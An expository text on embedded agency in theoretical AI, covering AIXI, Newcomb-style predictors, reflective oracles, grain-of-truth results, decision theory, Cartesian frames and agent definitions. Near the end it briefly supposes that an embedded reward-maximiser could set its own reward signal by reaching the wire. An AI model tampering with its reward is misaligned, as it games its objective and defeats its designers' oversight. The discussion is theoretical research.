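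An agent can't learn from its own death, which distorts what it learns about danger. Suppose AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence, thinks a ladder is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death on each climb. After surviving ten climbs, it puts the probability that the ladder is dangerous at 0.26, and after fifty, at about 0.005. The calculation is correct, but AIXI would become just as confident after surviving fifty climbs on a dangerous ladder as on a safe one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it takes shrinks toward zero for as long as it survives, whatever the true risk. If AIXI never climbs the ladder, it doesn't get this evidence and may go on believing that climbing would be fatal.

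This approach covers only complete destruction. A blow might instead scramble the thermostat's memory, or swap two wires so that it becomes the reversed thermostat. The device would then still work, but by a different rule. If we define its policy as whatever the physical object would do before and after any possible blow, the policy includes the environment's effects on the device, and a designer can no longer choose it.

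### Predictors and equals

An environment in the two-box model responds to what the agent has done, not to what its program will do later. Suppose a modified coin machine reads each player's program during round 1 and immediately pays a one-dollar bonus if the program will guess 2 in round 2. The coins are still fair.

Suppose two programs both guess 1 in round 1. Whatever they have seen, one then guesses 1 again and the other guesses 2. Their histories are the same when the bonus is due, so an environment must give them the same probability of receiving it. But one is certain to get the bonus and the other is certain not to, so no environment, as the two-box model defines the term, can describe this machine for both programs.

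We could write a separate environment for each program, but then we would misjudge what happens if the program changes. The expected winnings, counting the bonus and round 2, are:

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 1 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Guess 2 | $0.25 | $1.25 |

Within each column, guessing 1 earns 25 cents more than guessing 2. But programs that guess 1 earn $0.50 and programs that guess 2 earn $1.25, because the machine puts the two kinds of program in different columns. Philosophers call puzzles of this form versions of Newcomb's problem.

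Another difficulty arises when the environment contains an agent that reasons as well as the first one. AIXI considers every environment that a program can simulate, which may seem to include everything. It does not include an environment that contains another AIXI, because no program can even calculate AIXI's predictions:

1. Suppose a program could calculate the probability that AIXI gives to each of two possible next percepts.
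2. An environment could then run that program and always send the percept with the lower probability. AIXI would give each actual percept a probability of at most 1/2, and so give a sequence of t percepts at most 2^−t.
3. This environment is computable, so AIXI has it among its hypotheses with some starting weight, say 2^−50. The hypothesis predicts every percept correctly, so AIXI must give the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^−50, however long it gets.
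4. After 51 percepts, these two limits contradict each other. The program therefore can't exist.

Hutter's full definition of AIXI also includes hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but without being able to calculate how far off its estimates are. AIXI's combined predictions belong to this larger class, but its actions don't. Choosing an action requires determining which of two expected rewards is larger, and if a program can only keep improving its estimates, their order may change at any time. The program can't approximate AIXI's choice from below either. AIXI takes one definite action, so once the estimated probability of an action passed 1/2, the program would have calculated the choice exactly, which it can't do. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers.

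When AIXI meets another AIXI, its hypotheses therefore don't include the true environment, and the usual proof that its predictions become accurate doesn't apply. Game theorists had already encountered this problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game approach an equilibrium if each gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a **grain of truth**. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players use.

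*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how easily a set of strategies can fail to include a best response to beliefs about its members. One set for the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any beliefs about these strategies has the same form, so each player's beliefs can include the strategy the other actually uses. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response can fall outside the set.

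### Reflective oracles

A **reflective oracle** lets agents predict other agents as powerful as themselves. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it can't calculate. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and returns whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. That program may consult the same oracle, even about itself.

The obvious problem is a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it answers no, the program outputs 1, so either answer is false.

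The solution is to let the oracle answer at random in borderline cases. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer either way if the probability is exactly p. If it tosses a fair coin to answer the contrary program, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. This is the borderline case for p = 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. Leike and colleagues show that every reflective oracle must answer this program with a fair coin toss.

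They use such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also prove that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that settle on the right answers, but without any indication of when they have settled. AIXI itself may be harder to compute than this, unless we accept an approximately optimal version.

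The 2016 proof didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, according to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, whose authors include Leike and Taylor. The newer paper gives a corrected solution with two main results about convergence:

- If the players know the rules of a repeated game but not each other's strategies, Bayesian players come to play an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.
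- If they don't know the rules either, they still reach one if they use *Thompson sampling*. A player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

The random choices in Thompson sampling lead a player to try actions that an ordinary Bayesian player might avoid forever, as AIXI can when it has a dogmatic prior.

Reflective oracles let agents reason about others as powerful as themselves, but they assume unlimited computation and so ignore the time that thinking takes. The agents must also share one oracle, because different oracles can answer borderline cases differently. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they consider the unlimited computation a serious drawback. With no limit on computation, it is unclear how such an agent would treat an opportunity to improve its own program.

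### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its actions as free choices. A more direct way to embed it is to use one set of hypotheses for percepts and actions, so that the same laws produce the agent's actions and everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study this version and call it *joint AIXI*.

Joint AIXI treats the agent's own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In one, the heater works and the thermostat sends "heat" 90% of the time. In the other, the heater is broken and the thermostat sends "heat" 10% of the time. After sending "heat", ordinary AIXI still gives the working heater a probability of 0.5, because it ignores what the hypotheses imply about its own actions. Joint AIXI raises the probability to 0.9.

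Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter test it on an environment that sends each action back as the next percept. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the resulting percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same percepts never falls below a fixed positive number. A person would spot the rule almost at once.

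This only partly confirms the expected failure, because no program can generate the troublesome sequences and joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if we rescale joint AIXI's predictions so that they always add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

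*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents have beliefs about *universes*, each containing both the agent and its environment. As in joint AIXI, an agent can learn from its own choice about the rest of the universe, especially about other agents that resemble it.

The clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 3 each and mutual defection earns 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability q, it expects

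3q from cooperating  
q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from defecting.

Cooperation is better if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. For exact copies, q is 1, so the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues report three main results:

- Their universal agents satisfy the grain of truth condition while considering every computable universe.
- Agents that satisfy this condition converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's policy is close to the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others.
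- If simpler universes start with more weight, an agent always begins by expecting some connection between its own policy and its environment. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one program take little more than 1,000, so universes with similar agents are simpler.

This framework doesn't treat an action as an independent intervention in the world. Its agents follow **evidential decision theory**, which recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. **Causal decision theory** considers only the action's effects. It recommends that an agent defect against a copy of itself, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. An evidential agent earns more against a copy, and also from the machine that pays a bonus for guessing 2. But a thermostat would look superstitious if it sent "heat" to make it more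 likely that its heater worked, since the signal can't change whether the heater is already broken. Meulemans and colleagues argue that their approach is the rational one for embedded agents, but philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

### Finding the agent inside the world

All these repairs still begin with a known agent. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) considers several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme version, the whole universe is one computation, and the agent is a collection of bits on the universe's tape that the rest of the computation can read, overwrite or erase. This one model covers hammers, predictors and thinking time. Wyeth and Hutter agree that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can tell us much about intelligence. Without a separate policy, a general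 theorem about agents has little to describe.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed **Cartesian frames** in 2020 as a way to compare different boundaries within the same set of possible worlds. A frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a table that gives the resulting world for each pair. For a heating system on one night, the table might be:

| | Cold night | Mild night |
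|---|---|---|
| Heater on | warm room, fuel burnt | warm room, fuel burnt |
| Heater off | cold room, fuel saved | warm room, fuel saved |

The agent can *ensure* an outcome if some row has that outcome in every column, and *prevent* an outcome if some row has it in no column. Here, the agent can ensure a warm room by turning the heater on, but it can't prevent a warm room, because the room might be warm anyway. It controls whether fuel burns, because it can both ensure and prevent that. It can neither ensure nor prevent a cold night.

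The table also shows what the agent can observe. An agent observes whether the night is cold if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one on cold nights and the other on mild nights. This agent doesn't observe the weather, since its only options are always on and always off. It would if we added the rows "on if cold, off if mild" (a working thermostat) and "off if cold, on if mild" (a reversed one). Garrabrant's definition derives control and observation from the table, whereas the two-box model starts with actions and percepts.

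A frame can also represent the machine that reads programs. Each row stands for a whole program, so one column can be "pay a bonus if the program will guess 2". But a frame has no time steps, probabilities or goals, so anyone who needs these has to add them. We also can't use a frame to decide which boundary between agent and environment is right. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent. And because every row must combine with every column, we have to assume that the agent could have been different while the environment's option stayed the same.

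Martin Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts with a universe in which nothing is labelled as an agent. His universes are collections of variables whose next values depend only on the present ones, possibly with some randomness. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all switch on and off according to the same rule. Some of the cells can form a *glider*, a small shape that travels diagonally across the grid. No cell remains part of the glider throughout, and in another run the glider may take a different path or never appear. Biehl concludes that the usual model of an agent as a fixed set of variables is too restrictive.

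He looks instead for patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For each way of dividing a pattern into parts, he calculates

log₂ [P(whole pattern) / (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …)]

and keeps the lowest result. If it is above zero, the pattern counts as an *entity*.

Suppose two independent cells each start black or white with equal probability and never change. The pattern "cell 1 is black at steps 1 and 2" has probability 1/2, and each of its two parts also has probability 1/2. Its score is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit, so the pattern is an entity. The pattern "cells 1 and 2 are both black at step 1" has probability 1/4, the same as the product of its parts' probabilities. Its score is zero, so the two cells don't form an entity.

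Biehl then defines action and perception for entities. Roughly, an entity acts if it could have developed differently in the same surroundings, and it perceives if, given the same past, it would have developed differently in different surroundings. His definitions agree with the usual ones when the entities are the agents of the two-box model.

The calculation isn't feasible for large systems without major approximations, and Biehl applies his definitions only to universes with two variables. He also leaves goal-directedness undefined, although his working definition of an agent requires it. A soap bubble can be an entity too, so the search finds possible agents but doesn't yet identify which of them are agents.

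### What goals and rewards change

The perception-action account needs a boundary, a set of percepts and actions, and a policy that survives, so Jiang's boundary problem, a changing body and the hammer all affect it directly. Thinking time affects it less because a slow program still has a policy. Computation becomes a problem only when someone asks which policy is best.

This question does arise for the goal-based and reward-based accounts. If an observer attributes a goal to a chess program by comparing its moves with perfect play, mistakes caused by a lack of time can look like evidence that winning isn't its goal. Comparing it with other programs on the same machine would be fairer, as McGregor and colleagues suspected when they suggested bounded rationality. Predictors are also a problem for both accounts. Whether the winnings in the bonus game are treated as rewards or as the utilities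 of any other goal, guessing 1 still looks better in each column. Universal intelligence doesn't cover this game, because it includes only environments that respond to actions.

A reward-maximising agent gets no reward after it dies, so it has reason to avoid death if its rewards are positive but not if they are negative. A goal about the world can still depend on what happens after the agent dies. For example, a thermostat whose goal is to keep the pipes from freezing may do best to keep heating on the coldest night of the year, even if that burns it out.

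Embedding also makes the delusion box problem more general for the reward-based account. In a real machine, the reward is a signal in a wire, so an agent that can reach the wire can set its own reward without a delusion box.

The biological version of the goal-based account has the least trouble with the possibility that an agent could be damaged, for example by a hammer. Barandiaran and colleagues base a bacterium's norms on its need to keep repairing itself to avoid falling apart, so by their definition, something that couldn't be damaged would have no norms of this kind. They still describe the bacterium and its surroundings with separate variables, S and E, so they need a boundary too, but they expect the bacterium to produce it.
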